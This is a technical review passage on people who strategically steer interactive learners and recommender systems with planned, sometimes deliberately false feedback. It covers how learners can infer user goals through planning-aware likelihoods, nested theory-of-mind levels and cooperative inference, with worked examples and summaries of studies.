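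Users and recommenders usually have partly overlapping interests, so the zero-sum result doesn't help them much. But the hardness results seem to matter little for everyday steering. They concern worst-case games, which are built to encode difficult puzzles and let the optimizer's moves change the payoffs of all the learner's options at once. Assos and colleagues list easier cases that other researchers have solved, including games with two actions on each side and learners with short memories. Someone who wants more fantasy films only needs a plan that works better than answering honestly, not a near-optimal plan for the next thousand clicks.

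### What the user has to know

To calculate the value of an answer, the user needs to know the learner's current model, how the learner updates it, and how it chooses queries. They also need to know their own goal precisely enough to compare the possible next queries. Few people know all of this about a commercial recommender, but experimenters can show it to participants.

In *Human Strategic Steering Improves Performance of Interactive Optimization*, Colella, Daee and colleagues (2020) asked 21 people to help a program find the highest point of a curve that only they could see. The program repeatedly picked a position, favouring those where its estimate was high or very uncertain, and prompted the participant for the curve's height there. The screen also showed the program's current estimate and its uncertainty.

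Participants often gave heights they could see were wrong. They found higher points than the same program did with true answers, and found them faster. Most did better than the program alone. Of the two who did worse, one hadn't understood the task and the other had sometimes answered at random to see what would happen. Moderate exaggeration seemed to work best. In a small pilot that didn't show past answers or the program's state, people were much less able to steer the program.

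This is good evidence that people can plan useful false answers when they can see the learner's estimates, but it is weak evidence about ordinary users. Of the 21 participants, 18 had a background in computing, technology or engineering, and a recommender doesn't display its estimates.

A user's knowledge of the learner's state can also go out of date. Mirenzi and Admoni give the example of a family teaching a robot to lay the table. One person teaches it about cutlery on Monday, and on Thursday another corrects where it puts the mugs. The first person then returns and wastes time on the mugs, not knowing that the mistake has been fixed. People who share a streaming account have a similar problem.

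In their simulations, teachers chose pairs of examples to show what the robot should prefer. The number of rounds needed to reach a fixed level of agreement with the true preferences grew with the number of features in the task:

| Who chooses the comparisons | Rounds needed per feature |
|---|---|
| The learner | about 1.6 |
| Teachers who always know the learner's state | about 0.8 |
| Four teachers taking turns, unaware of each other's lessons | about 1.1 |
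| The same four, with the learner reporting something it already knows at the start of each turn | about 0.95 |

The learner calculated what the teacher had missed and chose each report to correct it. In a study with 101 people, these reports also improved what the robot had learned by the end, but the effect was small (about 0.3 standard deviations compared with no reports).

### When part of the learner is hidden

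A user who can't see the learner's state, or doesn't know its rules, faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). They assign a probability to each possible state or set of rules, and update these probabilities as they see what the learner does. Their feedback can then both steer the learner and help them infer its state or rules.

Suppose the cat-video user doesn't know whether the platform counts watching time. Watching the clip without liking it is worth 7 if the platform doesn't count watching time and 4 if it does, while skipping is worth 6. A user who thinks only about this clip should skip it at even odds, because watching is then worth 5.5 on average. They should watch only if they are more than two-thirds sure that watching time doesn't count.

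But watching also shows them which kind of platform it is, because the feed either fills with cats or doesn't. Once they know, they can make the right choice every time, which raises the average value of each later such choice from 6 to 6.5. Testing lowers the value of the current choice by 0.5, so it is worth doing if they expect at least two more such choices.

Testing doesn't always work. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, consider an optimizer who doesn't know the learner's payoffs and knows only that the learner is "no-regret", meaning that in the long run it does about as well per round as the best single option in hindsight would have done. They construct two possible sets of learner payoffs such that, whatever the optimizer does, it will fall short against some no-regret learner in one of the two cases. It loses a constant amount per round compared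 with the best it could do by committing to a fixed strategy if it knew the payoffs. But if the optimizer knows enough about the learner's update rule, it can spend a small share of the rounds working out the payoffs and then steer successfully.

*Teaching to Learn* (Çelikok, Murena and Kaski, 2020) models a learner whose way of learning is hidden and can change. The teacher is a program, and the learner is a simulated person choosing variables for a statistical model. The state consists of the learner's current model, which the teacher can see, and an inner state, which it can't. The inner state determines whether the learner understands that including several nearly identical variables is a mistake.

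The teacher infers the learner's inner state from which suggestions the learner accepts. It draws a guess about the learner from its current beliefs, simulates the results of each possible action, takes the best action, and repeats this after every response. It can suggest a variable or take a tutoring step, which carries a larger penalty but has a 50% chance of making a naive learner understand.

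If only the current dataset matters, the best plan is never to show a naive learner the redundant variables. But naive learners left alone with ten new datasets had an average error penalty of 12.3, compared with 2.2 for learners who understood the problem. Çelikok and colleagues call this plan manipulation, which they measure by how far the learner's final model is from the one it would have built alone from all the data. They prove that a teacher who can't bring the learner to a suitable inner state must either manipulate it or accept a worse model than the learner could have reached, and they apply this result to the false answers in Peltola and colleagues' work. Recommender users are usually in this position, since they can change what data the system receives but not how it learns from that data.

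Recent work with language models uses practice instead of explicit planning. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025), two copies of a small language model played repeated games while both were learning. One copy, the shaper, updated less often than its opponent and was trained on its total reward across several of the opponent's updates. The shaper saw only a running count of past outcomes, not the opponent's parameters.

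In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners ended up betraying each other and earned 1 point each per round. When one player was a shaper, it earned 3.96 and its opponent 0.10. In the stag hunt, where both players do best if they cooperate but each has a safer option, the shaper raised the average for both from 1.30 to 3.96. The shaper needed no description of the opponent's learning rule, but it did need 200 to 300 epochs of training, and the researchers trained a new one for each type of opponent tested. A person with one account can't practise nearly that much. *Sherpa* (2026) applies a similar idea to tutoring by training a language model through whole conversations with simulated students whose type is hidden.

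People without that practice may infer what the learner knows or fall back on a simple rule. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compared these two strategies in a task where a teacher watches a learner take a route through a network of rewards and may then reveal one connection. To make the best choice, the teacher must work out which connections the learner doesn't know. Most of the language models tested chose as if they were making this inference. One group of human teachers did the same, while the other scored lower and relied on shortcuts such as revealing the connection next to the largest rewards. Asking people to first mark three connections the learner might not know improved their teaching, and the improvement lasted after the prompt was removed.

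## How a system infers the aims of a user who plans

A false answer can be very informative if the person chose it for a reason. In the curve-finding task of Colella and colleagues, a participant could overstate the curve's height at one point to make the program search an unexplored stretch to the left. A program that models the participant as steering can infer that the peak probably lies to the left, while one that takes the number literally only records a wrong measurement. Colella and colleagues point out that steering can reveal information about the user's goal, but their own program took every answer literally.

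*Modelling User's Theory of AI's Mind in Interactive Intelligent Systems* (Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues, 2018), an early version of their machine-teaching paper, describes a learner that does use this information. It applies inverse reinforcement learning, a form of inverse planning. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning models a person acting in a world that follows fixed rules, such as a driver on a road network. Here the user's world is the learner, which changes with every answer.

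### From a plan to a likelihood

A learner that assumes sincerity expects a "yes" to item i with probability $\sigma(x_i^{\mathrm{T}}\theta)$, the formula from the ten-arm example, with the weights $\theta$ now describing the user's tastes. The planning-aware learner replaces this with the softmax choice rule, applied to the user's own decision problem:

$$P(y_t \mid h_t, \theta) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(h_t,\, y_t;\, \theta)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\beta Q(h_t,\, y';\, \theta)}}$$

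Here $Q(h_t, y; \theta)$ is the total reward that a user with weights $\theta$ can expect, given the history $h_t$, if they answer y now and plan as well as possible afterwards. The learner then applies Bayes' rule to all the answers so far:

$$p(\theta \mid h_t, y_t) \propto p(\theta) \prod_{s=1}^{t} P(y_s \mid h_s, \theta)$$

The learner observes only the first step of each plan. A user may think four questions ahead, but they give one answer, see the next question and plan again. The plans are connected because they all serve the same tastes.

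To calculate Q, the learner needs an assumption about how the user expects it to react. Peltola and colleagues assume that the user pictures an ordinary learner that takes answers literally. The planning-aware learner therefore runs a simpler copy of itself on the same history and simulates the copy's next question after a "yes" and after a "no". The user model only has to predict which answers people give, and Peltola and colleagues don't suggest that people solve a Markov decision process in their heads.

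To infer a user's aims, a system must assume something about how the user plans. Çelikok, Peltola and colleagues (2019) point out in *Interactive AI with a Theory of Mind* that inverse reinforcement learning has no well-defined solution unless it takes this planning into account.

### Why the current item drops out

For a user who looks one step ahead, the likelihood becomes

$$P(y_t \mid h_t, \theta) \propto \exp\left(\beta \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(h_t, y_t)\; x_k^{\mathrm{T}}\theta\right)$$

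where $p_k(h_t, y_t)$ is now the probability that the simpler copy asks about item k next. The current item's value v is part of the user's total whichever answer they give, so it cancels. If the next item is worth A on average after a "yes" and B after a "no", then

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{e^{\beta(v+A)}}{e^{\beta(v+A)} + e^{\beta(v+B)}} = \frac{e^{\beta A}}{e^{\beta A} + e^{\beta B}}$$

It wouldn't cancel in the cat-video case, where the user gets the clip's value only by clicking.

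The current item still matters indirectly, because its features determine how an answer changes the learner's model. If the learner chooses questions without randomness, each answer leads to one next item, and the learner can treat the answer as a choice between the two possible next items. Suppose the learner asks whether "violin" is relevant, and would ask about "cello" after a "yes" and "volcano" after a "no". A "yes" then means that the user prefers "cello" to "volcano", and is not direct evidence about "violin". If the choice of question involves randomness, the comparison is between two weighted averages of items.

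In the ten-arm example, a planning-aware learner therefore treats the misleading "yes" to arm 6 as evidence that the user prefers the arms on the right, whether or not arm 6 itself is good.

The same answer to the same question can therefore carry a lot of information early on and almost none later. Once the learner has so much data that neither answer would change its next question, a one-step planner has no reason to prefer either. The model then gives each answer a probability of one half whatever the user's tastes, so the answer carries no information about them.

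### Two items and one answer

Suppose a learner has to find out which of two items, A and B, a user prefers. It starts with even odds and asks about A. A sincere user says "yes" to the item they prefer 60% of the time and to the other item 40% of the time. One "yes" therefore raises the probability that the user prefers A from 0.50 to 0.60.

Now suppose the user plans one step ahead. Either A or B comes next, and a "yes" raises the chance of A from 0.3 to 0.7. The better item is worth 1 to the user, the other is worth 0, and β is 5.

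| | Value of "yes" | Value of "no" | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.88 |
| B is better | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.12 |

The probabilities come from $1/(1 + e^{-5 \times 0.4}) = 0.88$ and $1/(1 + e^{5 \times 0.4}) = 0.12$. One "yes" now raises the probability that A is better from 0.50 to 0.88.

To become 0.88 confident about a sincere user, the learner would have to keep asking until the answers favouring one item outnumbered those favouring the other by five, which takes 19 questions on average. A system that elicits preferences can therefore ask far fewer questions if its assumption about the user is true. If the user is sincere, their "yes" justifies a confidence of only 0.60, and a learner that concludes 0.88 is overconfident.

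The saving depends on how much control the user has and how reliably they use it. If a "yes" raised the chance of seeing A next only from 0.45 to 0.55, it would move the learner to 0.62, hardly more than a sincere answer would. If the chances were the original 0.3 and 0.7 but β were 1, a "yes" would move the learner to 0.60, the same as a sincere answer to two decimal places.

Modelling a user as a planner can make their answers more or less informative. In the cat-video case, it made a skip nearly useless as evidence, because people who like cats and people who don't would both skip. In the two-item case, people with different tastes plan opposite answers, so the answer is good evidence of a user's taste.

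The result also depends on the user's goal. Keurulainen, Alcan and Kyrki (2024), in *The Role of Higher-Order Cognitive Models in Active Learning*, model a user who wants the learner to know the truth and values each answer by the probability the learner would then assign to the user's real preferences. In the two-item example, such a user who prefers A and is teaching a literal learner would compare 0.60 after a "yes" with 0.40 after a "no". At β = 5 they would say "yes" 73% of the time, rather than 88%. A learner must therefore correctly assume both what the user's goal is and whether they plan.

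### Learning whether the user plans

A learner usually doesn't know in advance whether a user plans. Peltola and colleagues deal with this by mixing the two likelihoods:

$$P(y_t) = \alpha\, P_{\text{planning}}(y_t) + (1 - \alpha)\, P_{\text{sincere}}(y_t)$$

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. The learner starts by treating every value of α as equally likely, then updates its estimates of α and the user's tastes together. Because the formula applies to each answer separately, α can also describe users who plan some answers and give the rest sincerely.

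With α fixed at 0.5, the two-item learner would give "yes" a probability of 0.74 if A is better and 0.26 if B is better, so one "yes" would move its belief that A is better to 0.74. The learner has to improve on this compromise between 0.60 and 0.88 by finding out which kind of user it has.

The learner can't tell a planner from a sincere user by a single answer here, because "yes" and "no" are equally likely overall for both. But if the learner asks about A twice under the same conditions, two matching answers are about 1.5 times as likely from a planner as from a sincere user, while one "yes" and one "no" are about 2.3 times as likely from a sincere user as from a planner. The planner is more consistent, and the learner can detect this without knowing which item is better.

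The full algorithm repeats the following steps:

1. Choose an item to ask about by Thompson sampling from the current beliefs about the user's tastes.
2. Add the question to the history and get the user's answer.
3. Take the simpler copy of the learner, which has interpreted all earlier answers literally. Add a "yes" to its data, refit it, and calculate the probability that it would ask about each item next. Then do the same with a "no".
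4. For each possible $\theta$, use these probabilities to calculate how likely a planning user with those tastes would be to give the answer that the learner received.
5. Calculate how likely a sincere user with the same tastes would be to give it, and mix the two results using α.
6. Multiply the current probability of each combination of $\theta$ and α by the result, rescale, and return to the first step.

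Step 3 takes the most computation. Thompson sampling needs only one random draw to choose a question, but the learner must estimate the whole distribution over next questions, twice. With a one-step horizon, it can do this once per answer and reuse the result for every $\theta$, because the simpler copy's behaviour depends only on the history. With longer horizons, the user's best later answers also depend on $\theta$, so the learner has to solve a planning problem as part of its inference. The virtual-arms shortcut keeps this manageable for horizons of a few steps.

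The learner can also infer β rather than fix it in advance. Peltola and colleagues did this in their first formulation, but in the later simulations they gave the learner the same β as the simulated user.

### Simulated users

The main simulations imitate someone searching for a target word. Peltola and colleagues took 10,000 words and represented each by numerical features derived from news text, so that related words have similar features. In each of 100 runs, they drew 100 of these words at random and made one the target. The learner then asked 30 yes-or-no questions about whether particular words were relevant.

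The probability that a word is relevant is set to $\sigma(-4 + 8s)$, where s is the word's similarity to the target. The target (s = 1) is relevant with probability 0.98, a word with a similarity of 0.5 with probability 0.5, and an unrelated word (s = 0) with probability 0.02. Sincere answers are therefore nearly always "no" until the learner gets close to the target, which makes the search hard for a literal learner.

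The study paired sincere users and one-step planners with three learners, and scored each combination on two measures. One was the total relevance of the words the learner asked about. The other was the concordance index, the probability that the learner ranks a random pair of words in the right order (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

| | Learner assumes sincerity | Learner assumes planning | Learner uses the mixture |
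|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere user | Baseline | Markedly worse | Similar to baseline |
| Planning user | Markedly better | Markedly better again | Similar to assuming planning |

A planning user helps even a learner that takes every answer literally, because the answers lead it to better words. A learner that also recognises the planning finds relevant words sooner and ranks all the words better by the end.

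A learner built for users who plan probably does badly with a sincere user because it becomes overconfident. An honest "no" to an unrelated word is weak evidence about where the target is, but this learner treats it as a deliberate choice between two sets of next questions and rules out tastes that it shouldn't. The mixture avoided most of this loss and kept most of the gain, so it is the natural default for a designer who doesn't know whether users plan.

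Users who planned two to four steps ahead did better than one-step planners when the learner knew how far ahead they planned, and the improvement was clearest at three and four steps. A longer plan lets the user accept a mediocre next question to reach a better one after that.

These simulated users were very precise. Values in the model are on the scale of $x_k^{\mathrm{T}}\theta$, which runs from about −12 to 4 here, and β was 20. A user would therefore pick the better answer 88% of the time when it improved the average next word by 0.1, and over 99% of the time when the improvement was 0.25. A real person could hardly tell such answers apart. When Peltola and colleagues reduced β to 5 in a variant of the task, performance dropped markedly, even though the learner knew the lower value.

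That variant also made more words relevant, which changed the results even at the original β. With more relevant words, honest answers were already informative, so planning helped a literal learner less, but a planning user with a planning-aware learner still had a considerable advantage. The pattern also held with 500 words instead of 100, and with data on wines and leaf shapes in place of words.

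A separate test with the wine data measured how much planned labels help a learner that doesn't model the user. The learner had to separate better wines from worse ones by asking for labels from a pool of 2,000. Its teacher planned one step ahead and, as in the earlier labelling example, knew every label in the pool. After about 20 labels, the learner was nearly as accurate as a model fitted to the whole pool.

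### Ten people and twenty words

Peltola and colleagues then tried the word search with ten university students and researchers. The participants saw a target word and answered yes-or-no questions about the relevance of other words, to help the system find the target as fast as possible. Each of 20 words was the target once for each of two learners, one that assumed sincere answers and one that used the mixture with one-step planning.

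The comparison was careful for a small study. For each target, both learners started with the same randomly chosen question, and they had the same interface and time delays. Participants used the learners in random order without knowing which was which. They had 15 questions per target and could earn a second cinema ticket by helping the system find the target quickly. The study also replaced Thompson sampling with a less random query rule to reduce the effect of chance.

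People consistently accumulated more reward with the mixture learner, and the difference was significant at the 1% level after 12 questions. The researchers tested every step separately, so the exact point where the difference became significant matters less than the steady advantage. With 20 words and 15 questions, even a program that asked about words at random without repeating any would find the target three times out of four. The mixture learner's benefit is therefore mostly that it finds the target earlier, which leaves more questions for earning reward by asking about the target again.

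The reason the mixture learner did better is less clear. The participants may have planned their answers as the model assumes. Or they may have answered sincerely but more consistently than the sincere model predicts, in which case a learner could have done better just by drawing stronger conclusions from each answer. Comparing the mixture with a sincere model that had its own adjustable reliability would help separate these explanations.

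The task was also close to ideal for the method. Participants knew exactly what they were looking for and wanted the learner to succeed. The learner's features were also the relevance scores that determined its reward. By contrast, a person browsing for a film may have no particular film in mind, and the system's description of films may miss what they care about.

### Later work with other kinds of feedback

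*Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) later applied the same idea to users who select examples. A teacher sees a random batch of labelled examples and picks one for the learner. An ordinary learner scores each hypothesis only by how well it fits the chosen example. The teacher-aware learner multiplies that score by the probability that a helpful teacher would have chosen that example over the others in the batch if the hypothesis were true. It can therefore also learn from the examples the teacher passed over, and in simulations it benefited from seeing just one of them.

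Yuan and colleagues also dropped Peltola and colleagues' assumption that the user and learner describe the items with the same features. They tested their learner with 20 students, who taught it which squares on a small map were good or bad. At each step the students saw ten arrows, each showing which way to go from one square, and picked the most helpful one. The teacher-aware learner did better than an ordinary one on every measure (p < 0.01), though it gained less from people than from a programmed teacher. It had no advantage when a program picked arrows at random, because it treated the random choices as deliberate.

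The method can work even with an unhelpful teacher, as long as the learner models the teacher correctly. In simulations where the teacher always picked the least helpful example, a learner that modeled this with a negative β still learned well, while an ordinary learner barely improved.

*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022), a larger study, used accept-or-reject feedback, which is closer to clicks and skips. In its game, 135 people each directed three simulated robots across a map. The game assigned each person weights for four goals, such as saving time and collecting resources. The robots proposed moves and had to infer the weights from the person's feedback, on the assumption that people tend to accept moves that fit their weights and to choose feedback that brings the robots' estimate closer to the truth.

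The robots' ranking of the goals had a correlation of about 0.2 with the true ranking when they only proposed moves, 0.4 when they added a brief explanation and 0.5 when they explained in full. The difference between brief and full explanations was not significant. Yuan and colleagues report that the robots ranked at least 60% of the goals correctly within the first quarter of the game. This is less impressive than it sounds because, ties aside, a correlation of 0.2 means putting 60% of pairs in the right order, and guessing would get 50%.

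The study shows that explanations improved people's feedback. People who can see what a system is trying to do can choose better responses, and the system can infer more from those responses. The study doesn't show how much the robots gained from assuming that people were trying to teach them, because the robots used the same inference method in all three groups.

Keurulainen and colleagues consider what a user can infer about a system's beliefs when the system explains nothing. Their example is a car-shopping site that asks visitors to choose between pairs of prices. The site starts with the belief that most visitors want a cheap used car and a few want a luxury one. If it asks the most informative questions, those questions reveal what it is unsure about. When the site was nearly certain which group a simulated visitor belonged to, the visitor could closely approximate the site's belief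 from five questions. When the site was unsure about the group, 20 questions revealed where the two groups' prices lay and that the site was unsure, but not always its exact belief. A planning-aware learner could likewise model people as inferring its state from its questions, instead of assuming that they can see it.

Katt and Kaski generalise the likelihood in a short paper in the workshop proceedings *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026). They describe a user by what the user knows or wants, what the user thinks the system currently believes, and how the user scores the system's beliefs. The user chooses feedback by the softmax rule, based on how they would score the system's resulting beliefs. In this version, the user may have aims other than getting good items next, and may be wrong about the system.

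They simulated users who helped a program find the highest point of a function. Planned answers greatly reduced the program's losses compared with true answers if the user understood its starting beliefs, but could lead to poor performance if not. In a second test, simulated users chose which items to label for a recommender. Those who labelled their favourites and the items they came close to approving taught it much more slowly than those who labelled at random, although their choices seem reasonable. These tests show how planned feedback affects ordinary learners. Katt and Kaski give the formula for inferring aims from such feedback, but leave open how well that inference works.

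Speed is still a problem for systems that also plan their own moves around such a model. In *Cooperative Bayesian Optimization for Imperfect Agents* (2024), a program and a simulated user search for the best point on a surface by choosing one coordinate each. The program chooses first, so it has to predict what the user will do. It found better points than a program that didn't plan strategically, but it took about a minute per move, which is too long for someone scrolling through a feed.

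All of these methods assume that the user plans for a fixed aim. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) addresses users who are still finding out what they like, such as someone trying different kinds of film. The paper models the user as choosing actions and learning from the rewards, while the system observes only the actions. A viewer who watches a horror film to find out whether they enjoy horror isn't reporting a taste, and may not be steering the recommender either. A model that assumes a mixture of sincere and planning users would have to classify the choice as one or the other.

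## When the user models the system modelling the user

A planning-aware learner assumes that the user chose each answer to steer a simpler learner that takes answers literally. But the user is now answering the planning-aware learner. A user who finds this out has reason to change their plan, and if they do, the learner's model of them will be out of date.

In the earlier two-item example, a user who preferred A expected a "yes" to raise the chance of seeing A next from 0.3 to 0.7, and one "yes" raised the planning-aware learner's probability that A is the better item from 0.50 to 0.88. Suppose the learner now shows each item with the probability it assigns to that item being better. A "yes" then gives A a chance of 0.88 and a "no" gives it 0.12, so the answer changes A's chance by almost twice as much as the user assumed. With β still at 5, a user who realises this says "yes" 98% of the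 time. A learner that takes this into account should move to 0.98, and a user who knows that has reason to answer even more reliably.

The adjustments in this example soon become too small to matter. In other cases they shrink slowly, or the user and the system can settle on different meanings for the same answer.

### Nesting levels

The nesting level is the number of times one side's model of the other contains a model of itself. The ladder starts with a sincere user:

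| Level | User | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sincere: has no model of the learner | Literal: assumes a sincere user |
| 1 | Planning: assumes a literal learner | Planning-aware: assumes a level-1 user |
| 2 | Assumes a planning-aware learner | Assumes a level-2 user |

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) numbers the levels this way. Peltola and colleagues instead put their planning teacher at level 0 and their planning-aware learner at level 1, because they treat the literal learner as part of the teacher's environment.

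Milli and Dragan show that if the user and the learner have the same payoff, climbing the ladder together never lowers it. Suppose the user moves up a level first. The payoff doesn't fall as long as the user's new strategy, which need not be the best possible, does at least as well against the current learner as the old one did. The learner then moves up by playing a best response to the new strategy, which can't lower the payoff either. The argument does require both sides to move up, and a mismatch between their levels can lower the payoff.

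### Grass and pavement

Milli and Dragan illustrate the ladder with a robot that has to learn whether it may walk on the grass by watching where a person walks. It already knows that it may walk on the pavement. If grass is allowed, a sincere person walks on either surface equally often, and if it isn't, they always use the pavement. Suppose the robot starts with even odds that grass is allowed.

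If the person walks on the grass, the robot knows that grass is allowed. If they take the pavement, a literal robot compares a probability of 1/2 (grass allowed) with a probability of 1 (grass forbidden). Its belief that grass is allowed falls to

$$\frac{1/2}{1/2 + 1} = \frac{1}{3}$$

A level-1 person wants the robot to learn the truth. In the simplest version of the model, they choose each route in proportion to the probability that the literal robot would assign to the truth after seeing that route. If grass is allowed, that probability is 1 after grass and 1/3 after pavement, so they take the grass 3/4 of the time and the pavement 1/4 of the time. If grass is forbidden, they always take the pavement. The pavement is therefore four times as likely when grass is forbidden, so when a level-1 robot sees someone on the pavement, its belief that grass is allowed falls to 1/5.

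The same two steps give every later level. With even starting odds, the recursion for a hypothesis r and an observed action d is

$$p_k^{R}(r \mid d) \propto p_k^{H}(d \mid r), \qquad p_{k+1}^{H}(d \mid r) \propto p_k^{R}(r \mid d)$$

where H is the person and R is the robot. If the robot's belief after seeing pavement is q at one level, it is q/(1 + 2q) at the next. Its reciprocal therefore goes up by 2 each time, from 3 to 5 to 7:

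| Level | Chance of taking the pavement when grass is allowed | Robot's belief that grass is allowed, after pavement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/7 |
| k | 1/(2k + 2) | 1/(2k + 3) |

At each higher level, the robot draws a stronger conclusion from what the person didn't do. A recommender could reason the same way about someone who clicks on a drama when the screen also shows a horror film. At level 0, the click is weak evidence that they dislike horror, but at higher levels it is strong evidence, because someone who liked horror would have clicked on the horror film to show it.

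The average probability that the robot gives to the truth rises from 2/3 at level 0 to 4/5 at level 1 and 6/7 at level 2. Most of the benefit comes at these early levels. After that, progress is slow, and the robot's belief after pavement doesn't fall below 1% until level 49.

This slow pace comes from the assumption that people choose each route in proportion to how informative it is. If a level-1 person always chose the most informative route, they would always walk on the grass when it was allowed, and a level-1 robot that saw them on the pavement would immediately infer that the grass was forbidden. Milli and Dragan consider such a strict best response unrealistic for people.

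### Where the recursion leads

In cooperative inference, the two sides' strategies satisfy both equations at once. Each side then behaves as the other assumes, so further reasoning changes nothing. *Optimal Cooperative Inference* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2017) reduces the recursion to a simple operation on a table. Each row is something the teacher might do, each column is a hypothesis, and each cell measures how well the two fit. The learner rescales every row to sum to one, the teacher rescales every column to sum to one, and they repeat. This procedure is called Sinkhorn iteration.

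Yang and colleagues used known results about this procedure to show that it converges for square tables if each hypothesis can be paired with a different action that fits it. *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference* (Wang, Paranamana and Shafto, 2018) extends the result to tables of any shape, as long as every row and column has a nonzero entry. Both results assume that all hypotheses and all actions start out equally likely, but *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (2019) shows that a version of the same scaling also works with other starting probabilities.

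Convergence doesn't guarantee that the two sides understand each other. Yang and colleagues prove that, for square tables, communication becomes perfect only if there is exactly one way to pair every hypothesis with its own action. The grass example meets this condition because "forbidden" can only go with pavement, which leaves grass for "allowed".

The example fails the test if people even occasionally cut across forbidden grass, because both pairings are then possible and the recursion settles on a compromise between them. If people do this 10% of the time, the robot's belief that grass is allowed after seeing pavement converges to 25% rather than zero. At 1%, it still converges to about 9%. The robot also becomes less sure that grass is allowed after seeing someone walk on it. When people cut across forbidden grass 10% of the time, a literal robot is 83% sure, but further levels of reasoning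 bring this down to 75%.

These figures matter because a designer never knows exactly how often people slip. Wang and colleagues show that the limit changes continuously with the table, so a small enough error in the shared model changes the limit only slightly. But errors about whether something is possible have a larger effect than errors about how likely it is. In one of their three-by-three examples, raising a cell from 1 to 1.5 moved the limit by at most 0.034, while raising a cell from 0 to 0.5 moved it by 0.155.

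They also explain why the recursion can be so slow. The cell for taking the pavement when grass is allowed isn't part of any complete pairing, so it shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Deleting such cells in advance doesn't change the limit, and in the grass example it reduces the infinite sequence to a single step. A program can take this shortcut, but it helps a real user only if they reach the same conclusion.

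The theory also requires the person and the learner to start from the same table. For exchanges of several rounds, *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* (2020) has both sides update this table after each round and treats the learner's prior as common knowledge, but few users of a recommender know what assumptions about them were built into it before their first click.

### Stopping at a fixed level

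The easiest way to end the regress is to stop at a chosen level. Behavioural game theorists do this to describe people who reason only a few steps ahead. In level-k models, each player best-responds to someone exactly one level below. In cognitive hierarchy models, each player assumes that the others are spread over all the lower levels. The mixture model that allows for both sincere and planning users is closer to a cognitive hierarchy model.

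Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, found that an average of 1.5 steps of reasoning fits data from many laboratory games. Their model assumes that the number of steps follows a Poisson distribution, which at that average puts about 44% of players at two or more steps and 7% at four or more. If the sincere user is at step 0 and the literal learner is at step 1, then a planning user is at step 2, a learner that expects planning is at step 3, and a user who plans against that learner is at step 4. On that reading, many users would plan, but few would plan against a learner that expects them to.

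I would not lean on the exact percentages.

In those models a step-0 player chooses at random, whereas a sincere user follows their tastes. People also have far longer to get to know a recommender than a laboratory opponent. The music-player experiment and the surveys studied whether people plan around what they think a system counts, so they don't show whether people expect the system to recognize the plan.

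*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies cases in which stopping early loses nothing. In its example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes, and only the person knows which. They have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. The wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. A person who wants the wide shape must therefore start by placing a block at the side, but a person who wants the tall shape can start in either position.

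This has the same structure as the grass example. If a literal robot starts with probability b that the person wants the wide shape, then after seeing a block at the side its probability rises to at most

$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

With b = 0.2 this is only 1/3, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person puts their block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that they want the tall shape. Whenever b is below 1/3, the person cannot get the wide shape, however reliably they choose.

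A level-1 person takes the robot's reaction into account. Suppose the robot follows the softmax rule with β = 1, and each correctly placed block is worth +1 and each wrong one −1. For someone who wants the tall shape, placing a block on top is worth 1.76 and placing it at the side is worth 1.32, because the robot is less likely to make a mistake after the clearer signal. For someone who wants the wide shape, the side is worth 0.68 and the top is worth −0.24. The two kinds of people now choose different actions, so a level-1 robot that models the person as highly reliable can infer the goal with near certainty after one block.

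Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this pair of strategies is optimal, and that higher levels add nothing, if each goal has its own signal and the user gives up nothing by sending it. The cat-video case doesn't meet these conditions. Someone who wants ten more cat clips and someone who wants only this one would both like to click now, so one of them has to give up the clip for the system to tell them apart. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested their method only on the block-building example, with simulated people.

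### Beliefs about beliefs

A fixed level commits the learner to one view of how deeply the user reasons. An interactive partially observable Markov decision process (I-POMDP), which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi proposed in 2005, lets it stay unsure and learn from what the user does. An I-POMDP adds the other side's beliefs and goals to the hidden states of an ordinary POMDP. *AutoToM* (2025), which uses the framework to answer questions about what one person thinks another believes, defines the state for agent i at level 1 as

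$$is_{i,1} = (s,\; b_{j,0},\; g_j)$$

where s is the state of the world, $g_j$ is the other agent's goal, and $b_{j,0}$ is the other agent's belief at level 0. An agent at level 0 has beliefs about the world but no model of the other side, whose behaviour it treats as part of the environment.

A level-1 recommender would assign probabilities to a user's tastes and to what the user believes about the catalogue, such as whether it has any good horror films. A level-2 recommender would also assign probabilities to what the user thinks the recommender believes and wants.

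This approach requires less of the user than the others, because the learner can consider several kinds of user, including one who answers at random. Peltola and colleagues describe their mixture model as a small example, in which the learner has beliefs about just two kinds of teacher. But if a real user doesn't resemble any kind the designer included, the learner can only pick the nearest one.

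Peltola and colleagues list three computational costs:

- The learner needs probabilities for every combination of world states and beliefs, and there are far more of these than there are world states.
- The number of possible plans grows exponentially with the horizon.
- Solving the problem at one level requires solving it at the level below, and so on down to level 0.

Nesting beliefs inside beliefs quickly multiplies the computation. Suppose a program approximates each belief with 100 samples, and each sample contains a belief that needs another 100. Two layers then take 10,000 samples and three take a million. Peltola and colleagues wrote that approximations of this kind scaled poorly even to medium-sized problems, and that researchers had tested most recent methods only on toy ones. Their own learner avoids much of this computation because it stops at one level and has no outside world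 to track.

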